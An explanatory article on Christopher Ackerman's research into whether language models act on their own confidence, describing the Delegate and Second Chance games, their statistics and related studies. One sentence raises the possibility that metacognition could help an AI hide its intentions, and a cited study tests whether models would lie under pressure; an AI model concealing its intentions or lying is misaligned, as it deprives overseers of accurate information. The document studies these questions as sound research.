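# Do language models act on their own confidence? Ackerman's "Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs"

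## How can you test whether a model knows what it knows without asking it?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that write text one small piece at a time, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. They answer many questions correctly and many incorrectly, often in the same assured tone. *Metacognition* is the ability to monitor one's own mental or computational states and use what one learns to control one's behavior. A student shows it when she skips an exam question she expects to get wrong to spend her time on another. A language model with this ability could hand its doubtful questions to a person or a better system instead of guessing.

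In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Christopher Ackerman (2025) used two games to look for metacognition without asking the model how confident it is. In the Delegate Game, the model answers a question or passes it to a teammate. In the Second Chance Game, it must avoid repeating an earlier answer that it cannot see. Ackerman published two interim reports on the work, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* and *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, before posting the paper in September 2025. He revised it in January 2026 and presented it that year at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

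Ackerman studies metacognition partly because 20 to 30% of users already think LLMs are sentient, according to surveys he cites. Metacognition is much more limited than sentience, but it is a basic component of self-awareness and researchers can measure it. Ackerman (2026) adds a safety reason on his conference poster. Metacognition helps an agent learn and make decisions, but it could also help the agent hide its intentions.

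### Confidence inside a model

Psychologists describe metacognition as a loop between monitoring and control, in which a person judges how well she is doing and then adjusts what she does. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition for language models. Many researchers use the word for little more than a model revising its own output. Ackerman is stricter and requires a decision that depends on an internal state. His definition therefore includes *introspection*, which means getting information about one's own internal states from those states, without relying on outside cues. For example, a student introspects if she skips a question because nothing comes to mind, but not if she skips it because it is long.

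The internal state he has in mind is confidence, and a model's output offers a trace of it. At each step the output layer gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. When a question has four options and the model must reply with one letter, the *token probabilities* of A, B, C and D show how firmly it favors its answer. *Entropy* puts that spread into a single number:

H = −Σ p ln p

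The sum is over the four options, and entropy is measured in nats. A model that gives the options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.17 nats. A model that gives them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would reply with the same letter, but its entropy is about 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four equally likely options.

Probabilities like these are useful only if they are related to being right. A model is well *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right, and likewise at other levels. Ackerman traces research on this back to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022. Good decisions also depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which Liu and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity. A model that puts 60% on every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities give no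 indication of which answers are wrong.

Even sensitive token probabilities would not amount to metacognition, because they come out of the network's last layer and the model has no direct access to them while computing the next token. Ackerman hypothesizes that an internal confidence signal earlier in the network correlates with these probabilities, and that other decisions could use it. The test is whether any of the model's decisions depend on that signal.

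### The trouble with self-reports

Ackerman distrusts what LLMs report about their own confidence. Developers train them on a sizable fraction of everything people have ever written, and then train them to give plausible and pleasing responses. People write a great deal about their doubts and hunches, so a model can imitate that writing convincingly without consulting any state of its own. Asked about an obscure date, it may reply that it is unsure because people usually say that about obscure dates. The reply might even be accurate, since obscure dates are hard. Ackerman accepts that some larger models give well-calibrated verbal ratings after training on human feedback, but good calibration doesn't show whether a model consulted its own state to produce them.

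Ackerman also tested self-reports directly by asking every model for which he had token probabilities to place its chance of answering correctly in one of eight ranges, from under 5% to over 90%. He compared these ratings with the same model's choices in the Delegate Game. The ratings were mostly more closely related to *surface cues* than the choices were. Surface cues are features of a question, such as its topic or length, that suggest its difficulty without introspection. In most cases, the ratings were also less closely related to the model's entropy than the choices were.

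Later work gives more reason to distrust a model's stated confidence. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) found no significant evidence in any domain they tested that this confidence reflects a model's knowledge of itself in particular. An apparent exception in mathematics arose because reasoning models were trying to solve the problem in their written reasoning before rating themselves. That is a sensible way to produce a rating, but it doesn't require the kind of self-knowledge the question was meant to test.

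### What animal researchers do instead

Animals cannot report their confidence, so comparative psychologists usually test it by letting them decline a trial when they are uncertain. Smith (2019) recounts the first such experiment, from 1995, in which a bottlenose dolphin named Natua had to tell a high tone of 2,100 Hz from lower ones between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. Tones just below 2,100 Hz are very hard to tell from the high one, so an animal aware of its uncertainty should want to decline those trials.

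Memory tests work the same way. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, monkeys had to take the test on a third of the trials. On the rest, they could touch a check mark to accept the test or a thumbs-down to decline it and get a guaranteed food pellet. The forced trials provide a comparison, because a monkey that declines at random should do no better on tests it accepts than on tests it must take. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* describes an early experiment in which rhesus macaques were right more often on the tests they chose to take.

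*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) sets out four conditions for this kind of demonstration, taken from the psychologist Robert Hampton. The animal must have a main behavior that a researcher can score for accuracy, and that accuracy must vary. It must also have a second behavior, such as skipping, that regulates the main one and improves performance. Hampton also requires the animal to rely on a private cue, such as a memory, rather than a public cue that any observer could see.

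The review also describes ways to pass such a test without metacognition. An animal may have learned from past rewards that it does badly on certain stimuli. It may also pick the escape option by default because no answer comes to mind to compete with it, an effect known as response competition. Both problems apply to language models too, which have read far more about which questions are hard than any monkey could learn in a laboratory.

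### The Delegate Game

In Ackerman's games, the model can delegate a question rather than decline it. Before any game, he runs a *baseline test* in which the model simply answers all the questions. He records each answer, whether it was right and, where he can, the token probabilities. Like the monkeys' forced trials, the test shows what the model would have done on a question it later delegates. It also identifies which questions are hard for this model, so Ackerman does not have to assume that they are the same ones people find hard.

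The game has two phases. Phase 1 is a history that Ackerman constructs and places in the prompt. It contains 50 questions from the same dataset, none of which appears later in the game. For each question, the prompt shows the model's own baseline answer without marking it right or wrong. It also shows whether the simulated teammate answered correctly, but not what the teammate answered. Ackerman judged that 50 questions were enough to give a decent picture of the teammate's ability while still fitting in the models' context windows, the limited amount of text they can take in at once.

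Withholding a model's own scores prevents it from using them to decide when to delegate, which would require no introspection. In *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* Ackerman describes a variant in which the models did see their scores. They delegated better on factual questions, and when they volunteered reasons, they repeatedly cited their earlier scores.

In phase 2 the model gets new questions, one at a time. It can answer each one or reply "T" to hand it to the teammate. Its goal is to maximize the number of questions the team gets right, and rating its confidence would not add to that number.

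The teammate is meant to make models rely less on surface cues. A reader of the first interim report asked whether a model could do well just by telling harder questions from easier ones, without a clear picture of itself. Ackerman replied that this concern was why he had not simply let models pass. The teammate's record gives the model a second estimate of how hard the questions are, which may make it rely less on the estimate it absorbed in training. Seeing another player answer differently should also discourage the model from working out how one is "supposed" to respond. Ackerman acknowledges that the design reduces reliance on surface cues without eliminating it. Varying the teammate's accuracy also lets him check whether a model delegates more to a strong partner than to a weak one, as it should if it has understood the game.

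Putting "T" next to the answer letters can cause response competition, a known concern in animal research. Ackerman did this deliberately so that models would consider possible answers before deciding whether to answer. As a check, he also built a decision-only version, in which the model first chooses whether to answer and sees the question again only if it chooses to.

To see what success would look like, suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% on the other half, while its teammate is right 60% of the time on both halves.

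| What the model does | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | 50% |
| Delegates a random half | 55% |
| Delegates everything | 60% |
| Answers its good half, delegates the rest | 75% |

The 15-point gap between the last two rows comes entirely from telling the two halves apart. A model that can only partly tell them apart gains much less. If it answers 70% of its good half and 30% of its bad half, the team scores 63%, barely better than if the model had passed every question to its teammate.

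### Questions and models

Ackerman began with 447 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the public dataset GPQA and 500 randomly chosen questions from SimpleQA, a public dataset of short-answer factual questions on many topics. In his early experiments, models did much better at delegating on GPQA, but this could have come from either the type of question or the format, since GPQA tests reasoning by multiple choice and SimpleQA tests facts by free response. He therefore converted each dataset into the other's format. GPSA is GPQA with short answers, and SimpleMC is SimpleQA with four options, for which Claude Opus 4 wrote plausible wrong answers.

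Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, but when a short answer did not exactly match the reference, Ackerman asked three LLMs to judge it and dropped the question if they disagreed. None of the judges came from the same provider as the model being tested. Average baseline accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so every model had both right and wrong answers to distinguish.

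The models come from six providers. The dates below are release dates or, where Ackerman gives none, the dates in the models' version names.

| Provider | Models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet (Feb 2024), Claude 3 Haiku (Mar 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.1 (Aug 2025) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini (Jul 2024), GPT-4o (Aug 2024), GPT-4.1 (Apr 2025), GPT-5 (Aug 2025) |
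| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Apr 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite (Jul 2025) |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Feb 2025) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (Dec 2024) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 (Jul 2025) |

That makes 16 models, though Ackerman counts 17 in his text. He ran the Gemini 2.5 models both with and without *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out reasoning before it answers, so the total depends on how you count those runs. He ran GPT-5 without thinking mode.

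### Measuring the use of confidence

Team accuracy is a blunt measure because a model with a good sense of its own confidence could still score badly if it hardly ever delegates. Ackerman's main measures instead assess how closely the model's choice to answer or delegate follows its state at baseline.

One measure correlates the choice with baseline correctness. In the invented example, ideal delegation gives a correlation of 0.8, and the blurred version gives 0.32. Even ideal delegation falls short of 1 because the model sometimes fails on its good half and sometimes guesses right on its bad half. Correctness is thus a demanding standard, since surprises that no confidence signal could have predicted lower the model's score.

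The other measure uses baseline entropy, and a model that acts on its confidence should delegate more when entropy is high. Entropy can distinguish a right answer at 0.97 from a right answer at 0.4, which correctness alone cannot. But it requires token probabilities, which some providers do not release, so for three of the Claude models Ackerman sampled answers repeatedly and used their frequencies instead. He restricts the measure to multiple choice because short answers vary too much in wording for their entropy to be defined simply.

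Either correlation could arise without introspection. If a model is bad at chemistry and delegates whatever looks like chemistry, its choices will line up with its errors. Ackerman therefore reports *partial correlations*, which measure the relationship that remains after removing what other listed variables explain. With one such variable z, the formula is:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

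Suppose answering correlates at 0.4 with being right, and question length correlates at −0.5 with both. The partial correlation controlling for length is then (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.2, so length accounts for half the apparent effect.

Ackerman controls for scientific domain and human-rated difficulty in the GPQA questions, and for topic and answer type in the SimpleQA questions. In every dataset, he also controls for the length of the question and its percentage of non-alphabetic characters. A model using a cue he did not control for could still appear to introspect, which is one reason Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behavior alone cannot establish strong claims about introspection.

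To control for subtler cues, Ackerman uses the model's own estimate of how hard each question is for people. Where token probabilities are available, he asks the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer correctly, and offers seven ranges from under 5% to over 80%. He averages the midpoints of the ranges, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, so an even split between 20–40% and 40–60% gives an estimate of 40%. If the model delegates only questions it thinks most people would find hard, this control should account for the effect. But the model's guess about other people could draw on its own confidence, in which case the control would also remove part of the signal.

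## Do models act on their own confidence, and how strongly?

Many of the models Ackerman tested act on their own confidence, but only weakly, and rarely on every kind of question. He first checked whether models tend to answer the questions they had got right at baseline. After he controlled for surface cues, the partial correlation between answering and baseline correctness was at most 0.3 for any model on any question set. Few models showed an effect on all four sets.

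A partial correlation of 0.3 means that baseline correctness explains about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in a model's choices that the surface cues leave unexplained. With an ordinary correlation of 0.3, a model that gets half the questions right at baseline and answers half of all the questions in the game would answer 65% of those it had right and 35% of those it had wrong.

### Confidence predicts delegation better than correctness does

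A model can consistently act on its confidence and still score low on this measure if it is often confident when wrong. Ackerman checked for this using the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models' AUCs were between 0.5 and 0.75.

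Suppose a model is right half the time, its confidence has an AUC of 0.75, and that confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong. If the model answers only when its confidence is above the midpoint between the curves, a rough calculation puts the correlation between its choices and correctness at only about 0.37. Compared with that ceiling, a correlation of 0.3 looks much less weak. The ceiling would be higher if the model had an internal signal more informative than its token probabilities, but Ackerman did not look inside the models for one.

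Baseline entropy avoids the problem because it measures the model's uncertainty whether or not that uncertainty is justified. On both multiple-choice sets, most of the models that return token probabilities delegated significantly more on questions where their entropy had been high. The highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5, which means entropy explained about 25% of the remaining variance in that model's delegation. This supports Ackerman's hypothesis that something earlier in the network tracks the token probabilities and influences other decisions.

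In Ackerman's first interim report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, a rise of one standard deviation in entropy on GPQA multiplied the odds of delegating by about 5 for Grok 3 and 8 for a GPT-4 model, although both estimates were imprecise. A factor of 5 would raise an even chance of delegating to about 83%. Entropy also predicted delegation better than correctness did, as we would expect if models respond to how sure they are.

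The Gemini models did worse on the entropy measure in thinking mode. After reasoning, they put nearly all the probability on one answer, so their entropy hardly varied between questions and could not correlate strongly with anything. They may still have had a useful confidence signal before settling on an answer.

### Stronger models do better, with exceptions

Both measures tend to rise with a model's overall capability. For correctness, the trend is significant on every question set except SimpleMC, where it narrowly misses significance. Ackerman's conference poster describes the trend as one over release date. Newer models are usually more capable, so these data cannot show whether capability or release date matters.

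The two newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, don't fit the pattern. Ackerman calls their results "lackluster" and "underwhelming". His second interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, had also found differences between developers, with Claude models doing better than their general ability would suggest and Gemini models doing worse. GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. Ackerman suspects that part of the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behavior, often using people's ratings of its replies.

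### Delegation rarely helps the team

A correlation shows only that confidence influences the choice to answer or delegate. To test whether those choices improve the team's accuracy, Ackerman compared the team's score with what the better of the two players would have scored alone. A model can reach that score without introspection by answering every question when it is the stronger player and delegating every question when it is the weaker one.

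Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat this threshold on any question set. It raised team accuracy by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, the team scored well below the threshold, so a fixed rule would have produced higher accuracy than the model's own judgment about each question.

Even Sonnet's gains may not come from introspection, since choosing by surface cues can also raise a team's score. In the first interim report, baseline correctness no longer predicted Sonnet's choices on SimpleQA once Ackerman controlled for such cues. In the second, which used different controls, baseline correctness still predicted its choices on all four question sets.

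### Why the effect is so small

Some models hardly ever delegated. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, so they had taken the teammate's record into account. But some were reluctant to hand over questions even when that record was perfect.

To measure this reluctance, Ackerman weighted each kind of mistake by the teammate's accuracy, t:

bias = FPR × t − FNR × (1 − t)

FPR is the rate at which a model answers questions it got wrong at baseline, and FNR is the rate at which it delegates questions it got right. A positive bias score means the model answers too often. If both rates are 20% and the teammate is right 80% of the time, the bias is 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12, because failing to delegate to a strong teammate is the more serious mistake. A poorly calibrated model can also get a high score, so Ackerman used a second measure where he had token probabilities, comparing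 the model's confidence in each answer with the teammate's accuracy.

OpenAI's models stood out for their bias toward answering. Ackerman tested four of them on two question sets in two formats each, and the bias was significant in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-5 had the strongest bias, which may explain its poor result. By contrast, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much in the second interim report. The same general pattern appeared in the Pass Game, which has no teammate, so misjudging the teammate is unlikely to be the cause.

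Such a bias can hide good self-knowledge. Suppose a model would get half of all questions right and delegates only 5% of all questions, each of which it would have got wrong. Its choices would still correlate with correctness at only about 0.23.

A model's confidence during the game may also differ from its confidence at baseline. When models chose to answer, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, and weaker models were less consistent. Nothing in the game gives models a reason to change their answers, so Ackerman attributes the changes to "noise" from the different prompt. If a prompt can change a model's answer, it can presumably also change its confidence, which would weaken any correlation with baseline confidence. When he removed the changed answers from the analysis, the lead of newer and stronger models shrank but did not disappear.

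Third, Ackerman suggests that models have a confidence signal but have not learned how to use it. He points to explanations that Claude Opus 4.1 added when the prompt did not require a single-letter answer. The model estimated its teammate's score fairly accurately, at 36 to 38% when it was actually 40%. But it also cited scores for itself that it had never seen, giving 22% before delegating one question and 64% before answering another. In a third case, it rated the two players equal, wrote that it lacked confident knowledge of the subject, and answered anyway.

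Ackerman takes these contradictions as a sign that no real internal signal was guiding Opus 4.1. They are weak evidence, because he rightly distrusts self-reports, and the model may give a muddled explanation for a decision it made on some other basis. Its poor score in the game is stronger evidence.

Grok 3's explanations suggest that a model can have useful information and fail to act on it. Grok 3 delegated questions to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 right, while mentioning what it would have answered itself. On SimpleQA, the answers it mentioned often matched its baseline answers, especially those it had been more confident in. In one example it repeated a baseline answer with a probability of 0.62, but in another, where the baseline answer had a probability of only 0.29, it named a different person.

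A later experiment found a similar gap between having a signal and using it well. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into models' reasoning. This strongly changed how often the models asked a tool for help, but the change had little to do with whether they needed help.

### Models follow misleading cues

Models also make poor use of a question's features when deciding whether to delegate it. Ackerman tested which features predicted delegation. For nearly 30% of the significant predictors, models delegated more on questions with the feature even though they had done better on those questions at baseline. Several models, for example, tended to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, which were among the questions they answered better.

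The first interim report describes similar mistakes. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet persistently delegated questions whose answer was a person, although it answered them about as accurately as the others. On GPQA, one model delegated more of the questions that people had rated difficult, even though its own accuracy did not vary with those ratings.

Ackerman also tested how much of Sonnet's behavior an outsider could predict. In a version of the game that showed Sonnet its own earlier scores, he gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same history and asked whether the player would get each new question right. Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal states, but its guesses still helped predict which questions Sonnet delegated, so Sonnet was probably relying in part on patterns that anyone could see. Even so, whether Sonnet had answered a question correctly at baseline still predicted its choice after Ackerman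 controlled for Gemini's guesses and the other cues.

In the full paper, surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as correctness or entropy did. These cues included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman concludes that models have a strong tendency to "play a part", meaning they respond as someone might be expected to when a question looks hard.

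### Could something other than confidence explain the choices?

The most obvious alternative explanation is that models respond to surface cues rather than their own confidence. The controls remove the cues Ackerman measured, but he also tested whether the game itself made models rely less on cues. It mostly did, compared with asking models how confident they were. He then compared the game with the Pass Game, in which a model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and can pass.

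The two games gave broadly similar results, but in the Pass Game a model's choices were more closely related to its estimate of how hard a question was for people. That estimate separated the questions a model answered from those it didn't with an AUC 0.07 higher than in the Delegate Game, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.0046). Entropy separated the questions slightly better in the Delegate Game, by 0.036, but that difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.0574). Adding a teammate seems to make models rely less on apparent difficulty, though the evidence that it makes them rely more on confidence is weaker.

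A lucky selection of questions could also produce an effect. Ackerman reran the game for some models with different random seeds, which changed the questions and the teammate's history. The more capable models again scored well above chance, while the weaker ones showed little or no effect.

Response competition is harder to rule out. If the model outputs "T" only because no answer letter has a high probability, delegation will rise with entropy even if the model never uses its uncertainty as information.

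A reader of the first interim report suggested asking for the decision first and the answer afterward. For the paper, Ackerman ran the decision-only version on several models that had already shown an effect. Their choices still generally correlated with baseline entropy after the usual controls, though less strongly than before.

The smaller effect suggests that response competition between the answer letters and "T" may have contributed to the original result, but the drop could have other causes. Ackerman thinks the awkward instructions may have confused the models. He had also picked models that did well the first time, and high scores tend to fall on a second test if luck played any part in them. Response competition cannot explain the effect that remained, because in this version the model produced no answer until after it had decided.

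### How the finding changed during 2025

Ackerman's early results looked stronger but less consistent than those in the paper. The first interim report measured accuracy gain, which is a model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer minus its baseline accuracy on all questions in the game. Six of nine models gained significantly on GPQA, typically by about 25 percentage points. The same models gained little or nothing on SimpleQA.

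This surprised Ackerman, because people usually know at once whether they remember a fact, but may need to work on a science problem before they know whether they can solve it. He suggested that models might get a feeling of familiarity from seeing the right answer among the options. SimpleQA has no options, so a model has to produce the answer from memory.

The second interim report extended the comparison to 11 models. Eight showed a gain on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. Ackerman then swapped the formats, adding four answer options to the SimpleQA questions and removing the options from the GPQA questions. At first the results seemed to support his suggestion. Several models that had failed on SimpleQA succeeded with options, and models did much worse on GPQA without them.

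Ackerman found two other causes of the errors. Models tended to delegate too much or too little, and this tendency differed between models and types of question. They also changed their answers during the game, and on SimpleQA the changes tended to be for the worse. A model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, but one that guesses a name or date without options will almost never be right.

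Changed answers can erase a gain. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right at baseline. In the game it answers 50 questions, including 35 that it got right at baseline.

| What happens to its answers in the game | Right answers out of 50 | Accuracy gain | Correlation of choice with baseline correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stay the same | 35 | 20 points | 0.4 |
| Multiple choice: 10 become wrong, 5 become right | 30 | 10 points | 0.4 |
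| Short answer: 10 become wrong, none become right | 25 | 0 points | 0.4 |

The model chooses equally well in all three cases, but only the correlation reflects this. Ackerman therefore switched to the Matthews correlation, an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, in this case whether the model answered and whether it had been right at baseline. On this measure, most models showed a significant effect on every question set, with a maximum of 0.32, and the differences between the sets were less apparent. The paper's partial correlation, a similar measure that also controls for surface cues, showed no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32) or between multiple choice and short answers (P = 0.08). The second P value is low enough that format may still matter a little.

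The new measure is better suited to testing whether models use their confidence, but some problems remain. In the second interim report, Ackerman argued that models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well enough that differences in the score reflected only how well models used that confidence. The AUCs of 0.5 to 0.75 in the paper weaken that argument. A strong bias toward answering or delegating also limits the correlation, as in the example of the model that delegates only 5% of its questions.

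Ackerman also changed the measure after he saw the results. In the second interim report, he says he originally planned to count a model as successful if the team was more accurate than its better player. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed that test.

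## Can a model anticipate the answer it would give?

To decide when to delegate, a model needs a sense of whether its answer is likely to be right, but it could have that sense without knowing what its answer would be. Ackerman compares this to having a word on the tip of your tongue, when you feel sure you know the word but can't recall it. He built the Second Chance Game to test for *self-modeling*, which means anticipating one's own answer or state of knowledge and acting on it.

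### The Second Chance Game

In one game, Ackerman shows a model a question from the baseline test with the model's own answer blanked out, writes "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer", and repeats the question. He does this even when the baseline answer was right. The model succeeds if its new answer differs from the old one. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* compares this to retaking an old test after you have forgotten your answers, with a list of the questions you got wrong. For each question on the list, you could see which answer comes to mind, assume you gave it last time, and choose another.

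If the model could see its earlier answer, it would only have to pick another letter. Seeing the answer might also make the model less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model given advice changed its answer 33.2% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 17.2% of the time when it could.

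A model may also change its answer just because the prompt is different, as happened in the Delegate Game. Ackerman therefore runs a neutral control with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." Here the model has no reason to avoid its old answer, so the control shows how often it switches anyway. His measure, the normalized lift, compares the two change rates:

lift = (game rate − neutral rate) / (100% − neutral rate)

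If a model changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game, its lift is 30/80, or 0.375. The lift would be 1 for a model that always changed its answer in the game and 0 for a model unaffected by the message.

Many models changed their answers more than the control predicted. Ackerman examined ten models in detail, testing two of them both with and without thinking mode, for a total of twelve setups. Nine setups had a significant lift on GPQA, and ten did on SimpleMC. Larger and newer models were more likely to succeed. The lift did not differ significantly between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.09) or between multiple choice and short answers (P = 0.26).

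In the second interim report, models changed their answers slightly more often when Ackerman insisted on a different answer than when he wrote only "Choose again." The increase was 3.0 percentage points on GPQA and 4.4 on SimpleMC, which suggests that the models were responding to the request.

Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as perfect self-modeling requires. In the interim report, which covered fewer models, the best figure was a quarter. A model that picked one of four options at random would give a different answer 75% of the time, well above any tested model's rate, so it would have a higher lift than any of them. A high lift is therefore not enough to show self-modeling.

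### Other ways to change an answer

A model could raise its change rate without self-modeling by choosing at random, choosing an option it finds implausible, or adding noise to its decision. Ackerman tests for each of these strategies on the two multiple-choice sets.

To check whether models were choosing at random, Ackerman looks at the questions each model got wrong at baseline. A model that guesses should do no better than chance on these. Every model with a significant lift did better than chance, so none of them was just guessing.

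Ackerman checks whether models are picking implausible options by looking at which option they switch to. A model that anticipates its first answer and avoids it should usually switch to the option with the second-highest token probability at baseline, while a model that picks implausible options should not. The interim report gives figures for four models, which switched to their second choice between 43.5% and 73.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for an even choice among the three remaining options. Both extremes came from GPT-4o, the lower on GPQA and the higher on SimpleMC.

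In the full paper, the Gemini 2.5 models failed this test in thinking mode. The failure may be weak evidence about self-modeling, because the order of the other three options may mean very little once a model has reasoned its way to one.

Noise should spread probability more evenly over the options, so Ackerman checks for it by comparing the model's entropy in the game with its entropy at baseline. In the interim report, entropy fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o but rose for Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Most of the models whose entropy rose showed no rise under the neutral prompt, which also blanks out the answer, so the blank itself probably didn't confuse them. Ackerman suggests that these models may add variability on purpose because they cannot anticipate their answers, though he isn't sure that models can control their variability this way.

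Rising entropy does not rule out self-modeling, so a model can do what Ackerman asked and still fail this test. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If it correctly anticipates its first answer and drops it, the other three options' probabilities become 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and entropy rises from 0.91 to 1.01 nats.

| Model | GPQA | SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini | Passes every test | Passes every test |
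| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, no thinking | Passes every test | No significant lift |
| Grok 3, Qwen 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking | Entropy rises | Entropy rises |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No significant lift | Entropy rises |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite, thinking | Second choice not favored | Second choice not favored |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No significant lift | Second choice not favored |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant lift | No significant lift |

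Only the three OpenAI models pass every test on both question sets. In the interim report, Ackerman considers GPT-4.1 the strongest case for self-modeling, although it had done worse than GPT-4o in the Delegate Game. On his conference poster, he concludes that assessing confidence and self-modeling are separate skills, and that post-training seems to play a key role in self-modeling.

Grok 3 shows how a model might anticipate an answer without using it. The answers it mentioned while delegating factual questions often matched its baseline answers. But on the short-answer questions in the Second Chance Game, it changed its answers no more than expected from the control.

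### Does avoiding an answer require a model of oneself?

For every model Ackerman could check, higher entropy at baseline predicted more change. He would expect the opposite from a person. If you can tell what you would answer, you should always be able to avoid it. You would repeat an old answer only when you weren't sure which one you had given, so uncertainty should make you change less.

Noise alone would produce the same pattern, because a small disturbance can change the answer when two options are almost equally likely, but not when one has a probability of 0.97. Entropy also predicted changed answers in the Delegate Game, where nobody had asked for a change. Noise is unlikely to account for the whole lift in the three OpenAI models, since they pass the entropy test and subtracting the neutral control removes the noise that any new prompt causes. But the pattern isn't evidence that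 they simulate their answers as a person might.

In the interim report, Ackerman reported the opposite, that higher entropy predicted *less* change. By his reasoning, that would have made the models resemble people, but he concluded there too that they differ from people, so the earlier sign looks like a mistake.

A model might also simply suppress its leading option, a possibility the paper's three tests do not address. Suppose the word "incorrect" cuts that option's weight to a quarter. If the options start with probabilities of 0.48, 0.46, 0.03 and 0.03, the second overtakes the first, and entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.84 nats. If they start at 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first still leads. This model would change its answers more often than under the neutral prompt, switch to its second choice, and do so most often when it was uncertain. It could also beat chance on questions it had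 got wrong, since a second choice is often right. With enough close decisions, its average entropy would not rise.

Such a model needs only a ranking of the options. One could reply that the top-ranked option is the answer the model would give, so suppressing it counts as anticipating it. If so, self-modeling in this game is much simpler than imagining oneself taking the test. A further control, telling the model that another player's hidden answer was wrong, could help separate the two accounts. If the model then avoided its own top-ranked option just as often as when told its own answer was wrong, its success would not depend on information about itself.

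Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made a similar comparison with verbal predictions. They asked models how they would behave in various tests, such as whether they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. Predicting whether one will lie differs from anticipating an answer about chemistry, but the result shows that a model can predict its own behavior without knowledge specific to itself.

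Ackerman writes that he knows of no earlier report of self-modeling in LLMs without special training. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes some earlier evidence from Laine and colleagues, who found that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at predicting their own outputs. Those models had to state a prediction, whereas Ackerman's game requires models to act on one.

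Researchers also use the term more broadly than Ackerman does. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) counts any self-report that matches a model's behavior, whether it comes from internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models. Even by this looser standard, current models are far from perfect.

### Recognizing one's own ignorance

In March 2026 Ackerman posted a follow-up, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, on theory of mind, the ability to represent oneself and others as agents with their own knowledge, beliefs and intentions. He tested 28 models released since May 2024 and ten people, and scored their actions, as in the earlier games.

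The player has one teammate and up to two opponents. In each scenario, characters put objects into containers, move them, and enter or leave a room. Anyone outside the room misses what happens to the containers. Ackerman then announces who must name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before the answer, the player can pass without losing points, or give up half a point to ask or tell someone what the container holds. Each model played the 26 scenarios ten times, with different objects and containers, and each human participant played them once.

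In one scenario, an opponent puts an apple in a box, and you leave while the others stay. You will have to say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking your teammate as correct, because someone may have moved the apple. In other scenarios you stay until the end, so you should pass. A player who always asks or always passes scores 50%.

In this self-knowledge task, the right action is the same for every player, and anyone can work it out from the story and the rules, whereas in both earlier games it depends on what the particular model knows or would answer. A model can therefore succeed at this task without introspection, and failure does not show that it lacks an internal confidence signal.

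When models had to act without writing out their reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any of the tasks. The most recent models matched people at tracking what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognizing its own ignorance. More capable models were no better at this than weaker ones. People did about equally well on all the tasks.

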